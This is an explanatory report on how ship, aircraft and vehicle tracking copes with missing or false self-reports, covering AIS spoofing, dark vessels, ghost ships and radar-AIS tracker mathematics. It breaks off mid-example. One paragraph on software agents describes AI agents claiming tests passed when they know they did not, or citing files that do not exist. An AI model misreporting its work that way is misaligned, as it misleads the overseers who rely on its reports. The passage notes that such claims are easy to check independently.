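# Robustness of multi-agent systems to missing and false reports from other agents

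## What do agents broadcast about themselves, and how does it go wrong?

Ships in a strait, cars at a junction and programs working on the same task each form a multi-agent system, in which every agent has to take account of the others. Much of what an agent knows about the others comes from reports, which are messages stating the sender's identity, position, motion, observations or progress. Reports are easy to send, reach past the horizon and around corners, and can include information that sensors can't measure, such as a name or a destination. But they can also be wrong or fail to arrive. A system is robust to these failures to the extent that its agents still avoid collisions or finish the job when some reports are missing or false.

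The plainest case is ships, which broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over open radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Suppose an officer in fog knows of another ship only through AIS, and that ship is making 20 knots. It covers about 100 metres in the ten seconds that may pass between messages, so its displayed position is nearly current while messages keep arriving. If they stop, the ship could be anywhere within a nautical mile of its last reported position after three minutes, and anywhere within about three miles after ten. The officer can't tell from AIS alone whether the ship switched off its transmitter, lost power or went out of range. The officer is arguably worse off if the messages continue but are false, because the display looks the same as before and a received message establishes only that some transmitter sent it.

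### What the messages contain

An AIS set consists of a VHF radio, a receiver for satellite navigation (GNSS, such as GPS) and connections to instruments such as the gyrocompass, according to *AIS Cybersecurity* (Levy, Gudess and Hendler, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed. All sets in range share the same two radio channels. Each channel has 2,250 time slots a minute, and a position report fits into one slot.

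The U.S. Coast Guard's *Class A AIS Position Report (Messages 1, 2, and 3)* lists the report's fields, which include an identity number (the MMSI), a status such as "at anchor" or "aground", rate of turn, speed, course, heading, latitude and longitude. Class A sets, which large ships carry, send this report every 2 to 10 seconds under way and every 3 minutes at anchor. Every 6 minutes they also send a longer message with the ship's name, call sign, type, dimensions, draught, destination and expected arrival. Smaller craft often have cheaper Class B sets, which transmit at lower power and less often. The simplest of these wait for a free slot before transmitting, so they may send fewer updates in busy water, where other ships need them most.

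Levy and colleagues outline which ships must transmit: those over 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships over 500 gross tonnage on domestic routes, and passenger ships of any size. Many small boats are therefore exempt.

The latitude and longitude come from the ship's own satellite fix. The Coast Guard understands that the overwhelming majority of position sensors connected to AIS are GPS. The format gives the position in steps of one ten-thousandth of a minute of arc, about 18 centimetres of latitude, but the error in the position can be much larger. A separate flag distinguishes an expected error under 10 metres from a larger one, and other codes show that the position is a dead-reckoned estimate, that someone entered it by hand, or that the ship's own GPS is unavailable for timing. So a ship that has lost its satellite fix may well broadcast that it has.

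Aircraft have a close equivalent in ADS-B Out, equipment that periodically broadcasts a "GNSS-derived position" along with identity, altitude and velocity, according to the definition reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Out*. The US rule, in eCFR's *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, requires aircraft to broadcast position and velocity at least once a second in flight. Slides from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, give the usual rate as twice a second for both position and velocity, and once every five seconds for identity. According to the FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Operations* (2019), aircraft have needed the equipment in designated US airspace since January 2020, unless air traffic control authorises otherwise.

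An aircraft must also broadcast how reliable its reported position is. It gives a containment radius, which the rule requires to be below 0.2 nautical miles, and the probability that the reported position falls outside that radius, which must be at most one in ten million per flight hour or per sample. These numbers are useful when the broadcast is genuine and the equipment works. But they arrive in the same broadcast as the position, so a fake message can also claim a small radius and a low probability of error.

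Cars do the same over V2X, radio messages between vehicles and between vehicles and roadside equipment. *Vehicle Information Exchange Needs for Mobility Applications* (McGurrin, 2012) describes the American design, in which a car sends a Basic Safety Message about ten times a second over a range of roughly a kilometre. The message contains the car's position, heading, speed, acceleration, steering-wheel angle and size. The latitude and longitude come from the on-board GPS unit, according to the field descriptions in Open Data Network's *Advanced Messaging Concept Development Basic Safety Message*. Europe's counterpart is the Cooperative Awareness Message, whose current specification is ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (May 2026). Cars send such messages if the manufacturer has fitted the equipment, as Volkswagen has on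 the cars studied in *CAM' Generation Frequencies, Trigger Distributions, and Pseudonym Changes* (Bauder et al., 2023).

### Self-report against measurement

In all three systems, the receiver relies on the sender to report its own position. Radar instead sends out a pulse and times the echo, and a steel hull reflects the pulse whether or not the crew wants it to. A camera needs only light from its target. Radar and cameras can miss things and don't provide a name or destination, but they don't depend on the other party's equipment or honesty.

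TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, can detect another aircraft only if that aircraft's transponder replies to it, but it measures the range itself from the delay of the reply. A wrong satellite fix on the other aircraft therefore doesn't affect the measured range.

A less obvious advantage of radar is that it measures the distance to another ship directly, without GNSS. With AIS, a bridge computer calculates that distance from two satellite fixes, the other ship's and its own, so an error in either makes the distance wrong.

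### Four kinds of failure

Three positions help distinguish the failures: the agent's true position ($x$), the position its own receiver calculates ($g$), and the position it reports ($r$). These normally agree to within metres. Everyone else receives only $r$.

Silence means that no $r$ arrives. The agent may carry no equipment, the crew may have switched it off or set it up wrongly, or the agent may be out of range. Jamming also causes silence by overwhelming a radio signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. Jamming the AIS channels hides many ships from nearby receivers, while jamming the satellite navigation frequencies stops ships from getting a position fix, which leaves gaps in their reported tracks. Many ships are silent unintentionally, although the common term for a silent ship, "dark vessel", suggests intent.

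An honest error is a report in which $r = g$ but $g$ is wrong. Errors from the ordinary workings of GNSS are small. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) puts those from severe geomagnetic storms at tens of metres and those from reflected signals at a few hundred metres at most. GNSS spoofing can displace a ship's reported position by kilometres. Someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals stronger than the real ones, the ship's receiver computes a false position from them, the navigation system passes it to the AIS set, and the set broadcasts it to everyone in range. Unlike a jammed receiver, a spoofed one appears to work, so there may be no warning flag. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, in an accident attributed to GPS spoofing, and its AIS track from the time shows a route it never sailed.

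AIS reports also contain ordinary mistakes. Crews enter the destination, arrival time and draught by hand, in whatever form they like. The Maritime Safety Committee's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a proposal from the 27 EU states, the European Commission and six industry bodies, would revise the guidelines on using AIS aboard ship. The *MSC submission on AIS data standardisation* (2026) specifies standard port codes, arrival times in 15-minute steps and a fixed format for draught, mostly chosen from lists. These changes should make the entries easier to read, but they will not stop anyone from deliberately choosing the wrong port.

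A falsified report is one that its sender knows is false. The onboard receiver works, so $g$ is close to $x$, but the ship broadcasts some other $r$. A ship can also falsify its identity. Raymaker and colleagues call this "self-spoofing", an unfortunate name because in GNSS spoofing the crew is a victim and may be in danger of running aground, whereas here the crew, or whoever controls the transmitter, falsifies the report.

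A track displaced by a counterfeit signal looks much like one displaced by a ship falsifying its own position, because the broadcast never gives $g$ separately from $r$. Raymaker and colleagues separate the two causes by counting ships, since a counterfeit signal covers an area and displaces many vessels at once, while a falsifier usually displaces only itself. The affected ships in a typical cluster in their data flew 30 different flags, which makes coordinated falsification on that scale hard to believe. If someone spoofs a single ship, the method classes it with the falsifiers and faulty transmitters, and it misses any displacement under 5 kilometres.

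A ghost is a reported vessel, aircraft or object that does not exist, so there is an $r$ but no $x$. *Threats at Sea*, the security firm Trend Micro's account of its early experiments on AIS, describes a fictitious ship with a name, identity number, flag, type, course and speed. The firm also considered a ghost that appears to be on a collision course with a real ship, which could set off an alarm and lead the real ship to turn towards shallow water. One sender can pose as many ghosts at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Trend Micro also found weaknesses in how all three of the online ship-tracking services it examined vetted their sources, so a false ship could appear on a website without ever being broadcast to vessels at sea.

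Ghosts are possible because AIS has no means of checking who sent a message. *Cybersecurity Challenges and Vulnerabilities of the Automatic Identification System in Maritime Transport* (Cichocki and Neumann, 2026) makes this point well but wrongly claims that AIS messages contain neither time stamps nor checksums. The Coast Guard's field list includes a time stamp, and Levy and colleagues show a 16-bit checksum in every transmission. Still, these fields offer little protection against false messages. The checksum catches accidental damage in transit, but anybody who composes a message can compute a valid one. The time stamp gives only the second within the minute, with no hour or date.

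| Failure | Does the sender know? | Trace | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes if the crew switched off; often not after a fault, a wrong setting or jamming | A gap in an earlier track, or gaps for many agents at once; none if the agent never transmitted | Radar, camera or satellite image showing an object with no matching report |
| Honest error, usually GNSS spoofing | Not at first, and perhaps never | Jumps, impossible speeds or tracks over land, often shared by many agents in one area | Radar; the sender's other navigation instruments; comparison between neighbours |
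| Falsified report | Yes | Odd motion or changing identity details in one agent alone; a careful lie may leave none | Radar or camera, at the reported place or the true one; identity records over time |
| Ghost | Whoever transmits it does | A plausible track with no object under it; sometimes many "agents" from one transmitter | Radar or camera at the reported place; locating the transmitter; proof of the sender's identity |

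These kinds of failure overlap in their effects. When a ship, for whatever reason, reports a position ten miles from its true one, sailors near the reported position have to account for a ship that isn't there, and sailors near the true position receive no report of a ship there.

### Why the remedies differ

A signed message carries cryptographic proof of who sent it and that nobody altered it. Signing would make ghost vessels much harder to create, provided that only real vessels can obtain keys, but it would not help with missing reports. A ship whose GNSS signal is spoofed will unknowingly sign a wrong position. A ship that deliberately falsifies its reports can sign them too, and the signature then helps an investigator afterwards more than it helps another ship on a converging course.

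Fines and inspections can deter a crew from switching off its transmitter or lying, but they don't help when the crew doesn't know its position is wrong. That crew would benefit from having a receiver on board that resists counterfeit signals, or a second way to determine its position.

Comparing an agent with its neighbours works when the neighbours' errors are independent. Regional spoofing causes correlated errors, so a ship whose position disagrees with the rest may be the only one reporting correctly. A Sybil attack defeats a simple majority vote because one sender controls many of the votes. Tests of physical plausibility, such as rejecting a ship track that crosses land at 60 knots, catch several kinds of crude failure but miss a carefully constructed false track.

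Independent measurement is the only remedy that helps with all four problems, and it works only within the sensor's range. A radar echo that disagrees with a report does not show whether the other crew is lying or has been deceived. The difference matters a great deal to an authority deciding whom to prosecute, though hardly at all to an officer deciding whether to turn.

### Reports about other things

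The same scheme also applies, though less neatly, to agents that report more than their own position. Engineers first designed V2X for cars to report on themselves. *Analysis of Message Generation Rules for Collective Perception* describes how, by 2019, researchers and standards bodies were extending it so that cars could also share what their sensors detect. In this collaborative perception, a ghost can be a pedestrian who is not there. Silence can also mean leaving out an object that the sender detected, and a receiver can seldom tell whether the sender left the object out or could not see it.

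Some cars would instead share features, the intermediate numbers inside a neural network that processes the sensor data. A feature has no "speed" field that a receiver could check against what is physically possible. Learned messages are even harder to check. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, a message may have no agreed meaning beyond how the agents came to use it in training, so even defining a false message requires care.

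Software agents that divide up a task often report their progress, such as "the file is ready" or "the tests pass." An agent may send nothing, misread the test output, claim a pass that it knows did not happen, or cite a file that does not exist. These failures roughly match the four kinds. The table's "Does the sender know?" column is difficult to apply to a language model, because it is often unclear what would settle the question. But checking a report independently, as radar does, is unusually easy, because another agent can open the file or run the tests again.

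## How often are ships' broadcasts missing or false?

An analyst ashore receives only the position a ship reports, so counting missing or false reports requires a second source. For silent ships, the best one is satellite radar. To find false positions, analysts mostly look for motion that no ship could make, then check whether neighbouring ships reported something similar at the same moment. The highest and lowest estimates both look sound, but they measure very different things. Roughly three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels are missing from public tracking, and under 1% of ships had an impossible track over about ten weeks.

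### Ships that radar finds and AIS doesn't

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compares satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. The images cover a little over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

Ships reflect radar much more strongly than flat water, so the software compares each pixel's brightness $b$ with a ring of sea around it and flags the pixel if $b > \mu + n\sigma$. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ring's brightness, and $n$ is a threshold that the team set between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then uses the patch of image around each bright spot to reject false alarms and estimate the object's length. A second network predicts whether the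 vessel is fishing from its length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port, and was right about 90% of the time on test data.

Matching the detections to AIS is harder, because the satellite takes its picture at one instant and the AIS messages arrive before and after it. The team used a year of tracks to work out where a vessel of a given class and speed would probably be in the minutes before and after a report. They scored each possible pairing by that probability, by how well the lengths agreed and by the chance that radar would detect a ship of that size. They estimated that the radar should have detected 17 million AIS-equipped ships, and chose the cut-off score that gave that many matches. They labelled the unmatched detections "not publicly tracked".

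On average, the imaged waters held about 63,300 vessels at any moment, of which about 30,000 were untracked. The untracked share was 72–76% for industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% for other vessels, mainly transport and energy vessels. Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing in AIS data alone, but 70% of radar detections of fishing vessels were in Asia.

Untracked vessels may still be broadcasting, because some governments restrict the data that shore stations collect, and satellites receive AIS badly in some busy waters. Most of the untracked transport and energy vessels in Asia were in areas of poor satellite reception, so many may have been broadcasting normally to nearby ships. Outside Asia, fewer than 20% of these vessels were untracked. The fishing figure is probably a better guide to how many vessels were actually silent, since many fishing vessels aren't required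 to carry AIS.

The radar also misses some ships. It detects over 95% of ships longer than 50 metres and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but misses most below 15 metres. It does worse when ships are within a kilometre of each other, and the team excluded waters within a kilometre of shore. They estimated that at most about 2% of detections were false alarms.

How often ships don't broadcast also varies a good deal by place. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, applied the same combination of radar and AIS to the open ocean between September 2019 and January 2020. Vessels that weren't broadcasting accounted for about 35% of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

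### Switched off or out of range?

A radar image can't show whether an untracked ship has a transmitter. Researchers who want to count how often crews deliberately stop transmitting therefore look for gaps in the tracks of ships that do transmit. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three causes for such gaps, which all look alike in the data: too many ships saturating the system, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and a crew disabling the transmitter.

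Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, dealt with this by throwing out every gap that had a plausible innocent explanation. Using satellite data from 2017 to 2019, they kept a gap only if it met four conditions:

- It began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded coastal channels and the changeover between shore stations and satellites.
- It fell in an area where satellites normally receive more than 10 positions per vessel per day.
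- It lasted at least 12 hours, since the number of satellites overhead varies too much for a shorter gap to mean anything.
- Satellites had received at least 14 positions from the ship in the 12 hours before it.

The last condition is the most persuasive. If satellites pick up a ship 14 times in half a day and then not once in the next half day, poor reception is an unlikely explanation.

These rules left 55,368 suspected cases of disabling. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the waters studied had at least one. The gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of fishing vessels' time at sea, with the lower figure counting at most two weeks of each gap. The share was highest for tuna purse seiners, which encircle shoals with a net, at up to 21%. The waters next to Argentina's fishing zone accounted for 16% of the hidden hours and the Northwest Pacific for 13%. Another 3% came from near Alaska, where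 the US authorities can still follow the trawlers through a separate mandatory tracking system. Crews have both lawful and unlawful reasons for switching off their broadcasts.

On a labelled test set from another satellite company, the rules had a precision of 0.86, so about one flagged gap in seven was a mistake. Welch and colleagues also report an F0.5 score, a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found. The score was 0.739, which, given the precision, implies that the rules caught only about half of the labelled cases. The true figure for deliberate silence could therefore be higher than 6%, especially as the method ignores short gaps and coastal waters.

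In one case, poor reception could be almost certainly ruled out without statistics, because signals from a fishing vessel's main transmitter stopped arriving while those from a beacon attached to its fishing gear continued. The beacon's track showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship to transfer its catch, which turned out to be authorised.

*Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes most unseen fishing activity in that region to technical problems such as limited satellite coverage, and only 11–16% to crews disabling AIS. The 6% from Welch and colleagues is compatible with this because it is a share of all time at sea, not just of the unseen part.

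Jamming also leaves gaps, usually in several neighbouring tracks at once. Park, Cho and Son (2026) searched about 966 million AIS messages from Korean coastal waters and found 98 shared outages that fit jamming and 48 shared distortions that fit spoofing (*AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*).

Park and colleagues had to remove faults that look like interference before counting events. Two ships using the same identity number appear as one ship jumping back and forth. Relay equipment that resends an old message with a new time makes a ship seem to sail backwards. They deleted a repeated report only when its position, speed and course all matched an earlier one and the ship was reported as moving. They called the remaining events "consistent with" interference. This caution is justified because AIS data contain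 no measurement of the satellite signals themselves.

### Tracks that no ship could have sailed

Raymaker and colleagues at Georgia Tech made the widest measurement of false positions, using commercial AIS data from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. A Kalman filter (a standard method of tracking motion) predicts each ship's next position as if its course and speed stayed constant. A report counts as anomalous if it falls on land, implies a speed above 60 knots, or lies more than 5 kilometres from the prediction. For instance, a ship making 20 knots should be about 1.9 kilometres further on after three minutes, and a report within 5 kilometres of that point passes the deviation test. The filter restarts after any gap of more than seven minutes between messages.

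After the team removed positions on land and speeds above 60 knots, only 0.3% of the remaining reports were more than 5 kilometres from the predicted positions. The thresholds are deliberately lenient. Container ships are typically designed for 19–25 knots, and even fast patrol craft sprint at 35–45.

An episode begins when at least 70% of a ship's reported points in a 30-minute window are anomalous, and ends after two hours without an anomaly. The team found 17,936 episodes, totalling 31,328 hours, on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of the vessels in the data. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less.

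The software then looks for anomalies that ships share. For each episode, it draws a line from the ship's last credible position before the episode to its first credible position afterward. It marks a possible interference zone where at least five crossings between different ships' lines lie within 50 kilometres of each other, roughly the line-of-sight range from a coastal transmitter to a ship's antenna. It drops ships whose anomalies no other ship shared.

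This produced 31 hotspots, which the team graded by hand:

| Grade | Hotspots | Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Distinctive pattern, plus outside reports of spoofing there | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asian seas |
| Newly identified | 9 | Distinctive pattern only | Baltic and North Sea, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands |
| Suggestive | 9 | Shared anomalies with a weaker pattern | Chinese and Russian rivers, Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

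The headline figure of "at least 22" hotspots with strong evidence of spoofing is the total for the top two grades. Ships in the Black Sea appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, and dozens of ships off Gaza appeared to jump to the same airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting.

The 13 corroborated hotspots have the strongest support, although for some of them the outside evidence concerns earlier spoofing in the region rather than the same event. The evidence for spoofing in the Gulf of Mexico is much weaker. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there seemed to jump north–south or east–west at the same time, across thousands of kilometres. The strict criteria flag 13 ships at the peak, while a looser count that accepts any single anomalous point gives 1,196. The same event appears in public US data, so a fault in the commercial feed is unlikely. But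 a fault that corrupted latitude and longitude separately could also produce a cross-shaped pattern, and nobody has independently reported spoofing there. Raymaker and colleagues call all 31 hotspots "persistent", even though a single peak of under three days dominates nine of them.

Several checks support the method. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, it flagged a median of under 0.1% of ships and never more than 1%. The 31 hotspots are also fairly stable. All of them remain when the 5-kilometre threshold is moved anywhere between 2 and 10 kilometres, but only 17 remain when 90% of points must be anomalous instead of 70%. These checks can't establish a false-alarm or miss rate, because no one has the true positions to compare against.

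The method misses small displacements, the spoofing of single ships, episodes under 30 minutes, and interference that leaves most of a ship's reports plausible. A counterfeit signal that draws ships gradually off course could therefore go undetected, and this is arguably the kind a crew is least likely to notice. Raymaker and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound on spoofing, which is fair as long as the hotspots they flagged are spoofing.

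### The grounding of *MSC Antonia*

*MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. The salvage and disruption cost millions of dollars. The false part of its AIS track was a straight line on a fixed bearing, which is much easier to believe than a position at an airport.

Raymaker and colleagues found the same kind of line in their data from about four months earlier. On 21 January 2025, the reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped to a straight track running north-east from Port Sudan. At least 11 other vessels within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The latitude of these false tracks matches that of *MSC Antonia*'s false track to five decimal places of a degree, or about a metre.

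That agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, and suggests that the same source was operating in January and May. It doesn't prove that the false position caused the grounding, since AIS data don't record what the officers saw or which other instruments they checked. The attribution to spoofing comes from incident reports. Still, someone monitoring these tracks in January could have warned ships about that stretch of water well before May.

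### Reports that someone falsified

Raymaker and colleagues checked their single-ship cases against sanctions lists and identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels, mostly oil tankers, as probable falsifiers. The number depends on how strictly they define an anomaly.

The main example is the tanker *Hyperion*, which the US, EU and UK sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. Its AIS reports placed it inland near Vladivostok during a period when it was making voyages to China. Other ships on the same route had no comparable anomalies, so a counterfeit signal affecting the whole region is unlikely. The false positions appeared only on approaches to port, where anyone could see the ship, so the deception would mainly work on distant regulators and trackers. In other cases, different ships reused the identity numbers of sanctioned vessels, which makes it hard to tell whether a sanctioned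 ship is hiding or another ship is impersonating it.

False reports about a ship can also come from someone other than the ship. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman of Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks vessels, investigated AIS tracks showing nine Swedish naval ships on manoeuvres that the Swedish Navy confirmed had never happened. He found a technical signature in the false messages, searched for it elsewhere, and found it in tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

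Fifteen of these ships, from seven countries, could be checked against satellite images. The images showed no ship when the signature marked the track as false, and showed a ship whenever the track looked normal. In one radar image, the 100-metre US survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* was missing from its reported position, although two fishing trawlers of 35 and 27 metres were clearly visible nearby. AIS also showed the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships off Ireland on a day when an optical image showed none of them.

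Only shore stations reported these positions, never satellites, and one station that supposedly received a ship's signal was more than 300 miles away. This suggests that someone inserted many of the messages into the data feeds without transmitting them at sea, although Bergman could not establish how. If so, ships near the supposed positions would not have received the messages, and the danger was more diplomatic than navigational. In June 2021 AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* sailing to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed it docked in Odesa. Days later the ship did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia considers its own, and Russian forces claimed to have fired warning shots.

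A more recent case seems to involve a vessel's own broadcasts. According to MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026), the shipping-intelligence firm Windward found that a Chinese research vessel had been holding position between Taiwan and the Philippines since 22 September 2026 while its AIS broadcasts gave a different location.

### The Gulf in 2026

Interference around the Strait of Hormuz increased sharply after US and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The figures come mostly from commercial tracking firms. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report, gives counts from Windward and Lloyd's List Intelligence. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* gives a count from Starboard Maritime Intelligence. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* is a vendor's press release. Lee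 Willcox-Jones of Satellite Applications Catapult gave the latest figure to a UK parliamentary hearing, as reported in The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

| Count | Period in 2026 | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,100 ships | 28 February | Ships with disrupted navigation in Emirati, Qatari, Omani and Iranian waters | Windward, in Hunt |
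| 1,735 events on 655 ships | 28 February to 3 March | Separate episodes of GPS interference, typically of three to four hours | Lloyd's List Intelligence, in Hunt |
| At least 1,000 ships | From 28 February | Ships in the Persian Gulf with navigation problems, judged partly by sudden jumps in their tracks | Starboard, in The Insider |
| 231 of 3,396 ships | From 5 March | Ships near the strait with impossible jumps or suspicious disappearances and reappearances | Pole Star Global |
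| 970 ships a day | June | Ships "jammed" in the strait, with no method given | Willcox-Jones, in The National |

Windward counted more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in four, so the two firms must define an affected ship differently or cover different waters. The Lloyd's List figures are the most informative for the first days of the war because they count ships and events separately and give a duration. There were between two and three events per ship on average, and the daily number of events rose from 350 to 672 by 2 March. The June figure implies far more disruption, but its only source is one sentence of testimony.

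Only Pole Star Global gives a total alongside its count of affected ships, and the affected share is about 7%. That count includes ships that vanished from tracking, so it may combine interference with crews switching off their transmitters. Windward reported that some tankers went silent or turned back in response to the interference. Traffic through the strait also fell to almost nothing in early March, so a lower count in a given week doesn't necessarily mean weaker interference.

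Raymaker and colleagues had found sustained interference more than a year before the war in a hotspot they label "Strait of Hormuz". The coordinates they list put its centre near Abu Dhabi, over 200 kilometres from the strait.

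## How does a tracker combine broadcasts with its own sensors?

An officer on a ship's bridge has to judge another ship immediately, mainly from the AIS receiver and the radar, whereas analysts looking for false AIS tracks can spend weeks comparing thousands of ships. A program called a tracker combines the AIS and radar measurements into one track per vessel, a process engineers call sensor fusion. Each track has an estimated position and velocity, with a calculated error.

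Trackers cope fairly well when AIS reports stop, because the radar keeps supplying measurements. They are much more vulnerable to reports that are slightly false, because AIS is normally so much more precise than radar that the usual formulas give it nearly all the weight.

### From measurements to tracks

The mathematics is easiest to follow in one coordinate, such as metres north of a fixed point. When new measurements arrive, the tracker first moves each track forward at its estimated velocity, which gives a predicted position $\hat{x}^-$ with variance $P^-$. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the error. It grows with the time since the last measurement. If the estimated velocity is wrong by half a metre per second, the prediction is wrong by 30 metres after one minute and 150 metres after five.

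Next comes the gate, which decides whether a measurement $z$ is close enough to the prediction to belong to the track. If the measurement has error variance $R$, the difference $z - \hat{x}^-$ should have variance $S = P^- + R$. The measurement passes if

$$\frac{(z - \hat{x}^-)^2}{S} \le \gamma$$

With $\gamma = 6.63$, the gate admits measurements within 2.58 standard deviations, which includes 99% of genuine ones. Trackers that also compare speed and course divide each difference by its expected error, then combine them into the Mahalanobis distance. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) describes a vessel that runs a separate filter for each radar target. Before applying the gate, the vessel rejects any match that would require the target to move implausibly far in the 2.5 seconds or so between scans.

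Several measurements may pass the same gate, so the tracker has to match measurements to tracks. One way is to use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs them one-to-one so that the total distance is as small as possible. Probabilistic matching can instead use several measurements to update the same track. If one echo has a 70% chance of coming from the ship and another has 20%, both move the track in proportion to those chances. This avoids committing to the wrong echo, but it can draw two ships' tracks towards each other when the ships pass close together.

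The tracker then updates the estimate. A Kalman filter does so with

$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K(z - \hat{x}^-), \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad P = (1 - K)P^-$$

The gain $K$ is the fraction of the way the estimate moves toward the measurement. It is close to 1 for a precise measurement and close to 0 for a noisy one. The new variance $P$ doesn't depend on $z$, so a false measurement that passes the gate reduces the calculated error as much as a true one.

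If a radar measurement $z_r$ and an AIS position $z_a$ refer to the same moment, the same formula amounts to weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_r/\sigma_r^2 + z_a/\sigma_a^2}{1/\sigma_r^2 + 1/\sigma_a^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_r^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}$$

Finally, the tracker may start new tracks from measurements that match no existing track, and it drops tracks that have gone too long without a measurement. In *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025), a standard tracker using coastal radar produced many false tracks when the threshold for accepting an echo was low, and missed vessels when it was high.

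### Is there a ship there at all?

Many trackers handle the last step by keeping a running probability $p$ that each track corresponds to a real object. One widely used method is joint integrated probabilistic data association (JIPDA). *The Pointillist Family of Multitarget Tracking Filters* (2015) points out that fixing $p$ at 1 reduces JIPDA to an older method that assumes every target exists. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) applies JIPDA to pedestrians. Its tracker first lowers $p$ slightly, in case the target has left, and then corrects it using the new measurements.

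The correction is easiest to write in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1 - p'} = \Lambda \, \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is how many times more likely the latest measurements are if the object exists than if it doesn't. Suppose the radar detects a real ship in a fraction $P_D$ of scans, and ignore the small chance that a genuine echo falls outside the gate. A scan with no echo gives $\Lambda = 1 - P_D$. An echo at $z$ gives

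$$\Lambda = 1 - P_D + P_D \, \frac{f(z)}{\lambda}$$

where $f(z)$ is the probability density that the prediction assigns to that position and $\lambda$ is the density of false echoes.

Gaglione, Braca and colleagues (2021), in *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking*, developed a tracker of this kind for radar and AIS. In their sea test, they set $P_D$ to 0.8 and confirmed a track once $p$ reached 0.99. With a single radar, $p$ would fall from 0.99 to 0.95 after one missed scan and to 0.44 after three.

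If the tracker treats AIS as another radar, a missing report counts as evidence that the ship isn't there. In Gaglione and colleagues' model, a missing report doesn't change the probability that the ship exists. They compared the two approaches in simulations with nine ships, three of which never sent reports. Their method used an average of 2.45 tracks to follow each ship, where the ideal is one. Treating AIS as another radar used between 3.67 and 4.81, and did worst when the assumed chance of receiving a report was highest. Ignoring AIS altogether used 3.64. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting missing reports as evidence of absence, because the method that treated AIS as another radar also discarded the ships' identity numbers.

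Their model allows for identity numbers garbled in transmission, but it assumes that every report comes from a real vessel, so it cannot reject ghosts. This amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero for AIS in the formula above. A single message then makes a vessel's existence certain, and no number of empty radar scans can lower that certainty.

A less extreme assumption may not be enough either. If each AIS message multiplies the odds that a ship exists by 20 and each empty scan multiplies them by 0.2, the odds for a ghost that sends one message per scan quadruple with every scan. This calculation wrongly treats the messages as independent. If the first message is false, the next hundred from the same transmitter add almost no evidence that the ship exists.

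| Step | Silent ship | Report with a false offset | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Without radar echoes, the uncertainty keeps growing | A growing offset looks like real motion, so the prediction follows it | Invented speed and course give a smooth prediction |
| Gate | The gate widens, and a neighbour's echo may pass | A small offset passes and a large one fails | New messages agree with earlier ones, so they pass |
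| Match | The echo has no name, and may be given a neighbour's | The report may attach to another ship's echo | The report may attach to a real ship, a buoy or a false echo |
| Update | Radar alone, with its larger error | The estimate moves towards the false position while the calculated error shrinks | The calculated error shrinks around an empty patch of sea |
| Start or drop | The track survives if radar detects the ship | A large offset starts a second track for the same ship | The track lasts as long as the messages do, unless empty scans count against it |

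### A false offset of 131 metres

Suppose the radar's error has a standard deviation of 50 metres and the AIS error one of 10 metres. The weight on AIS is then

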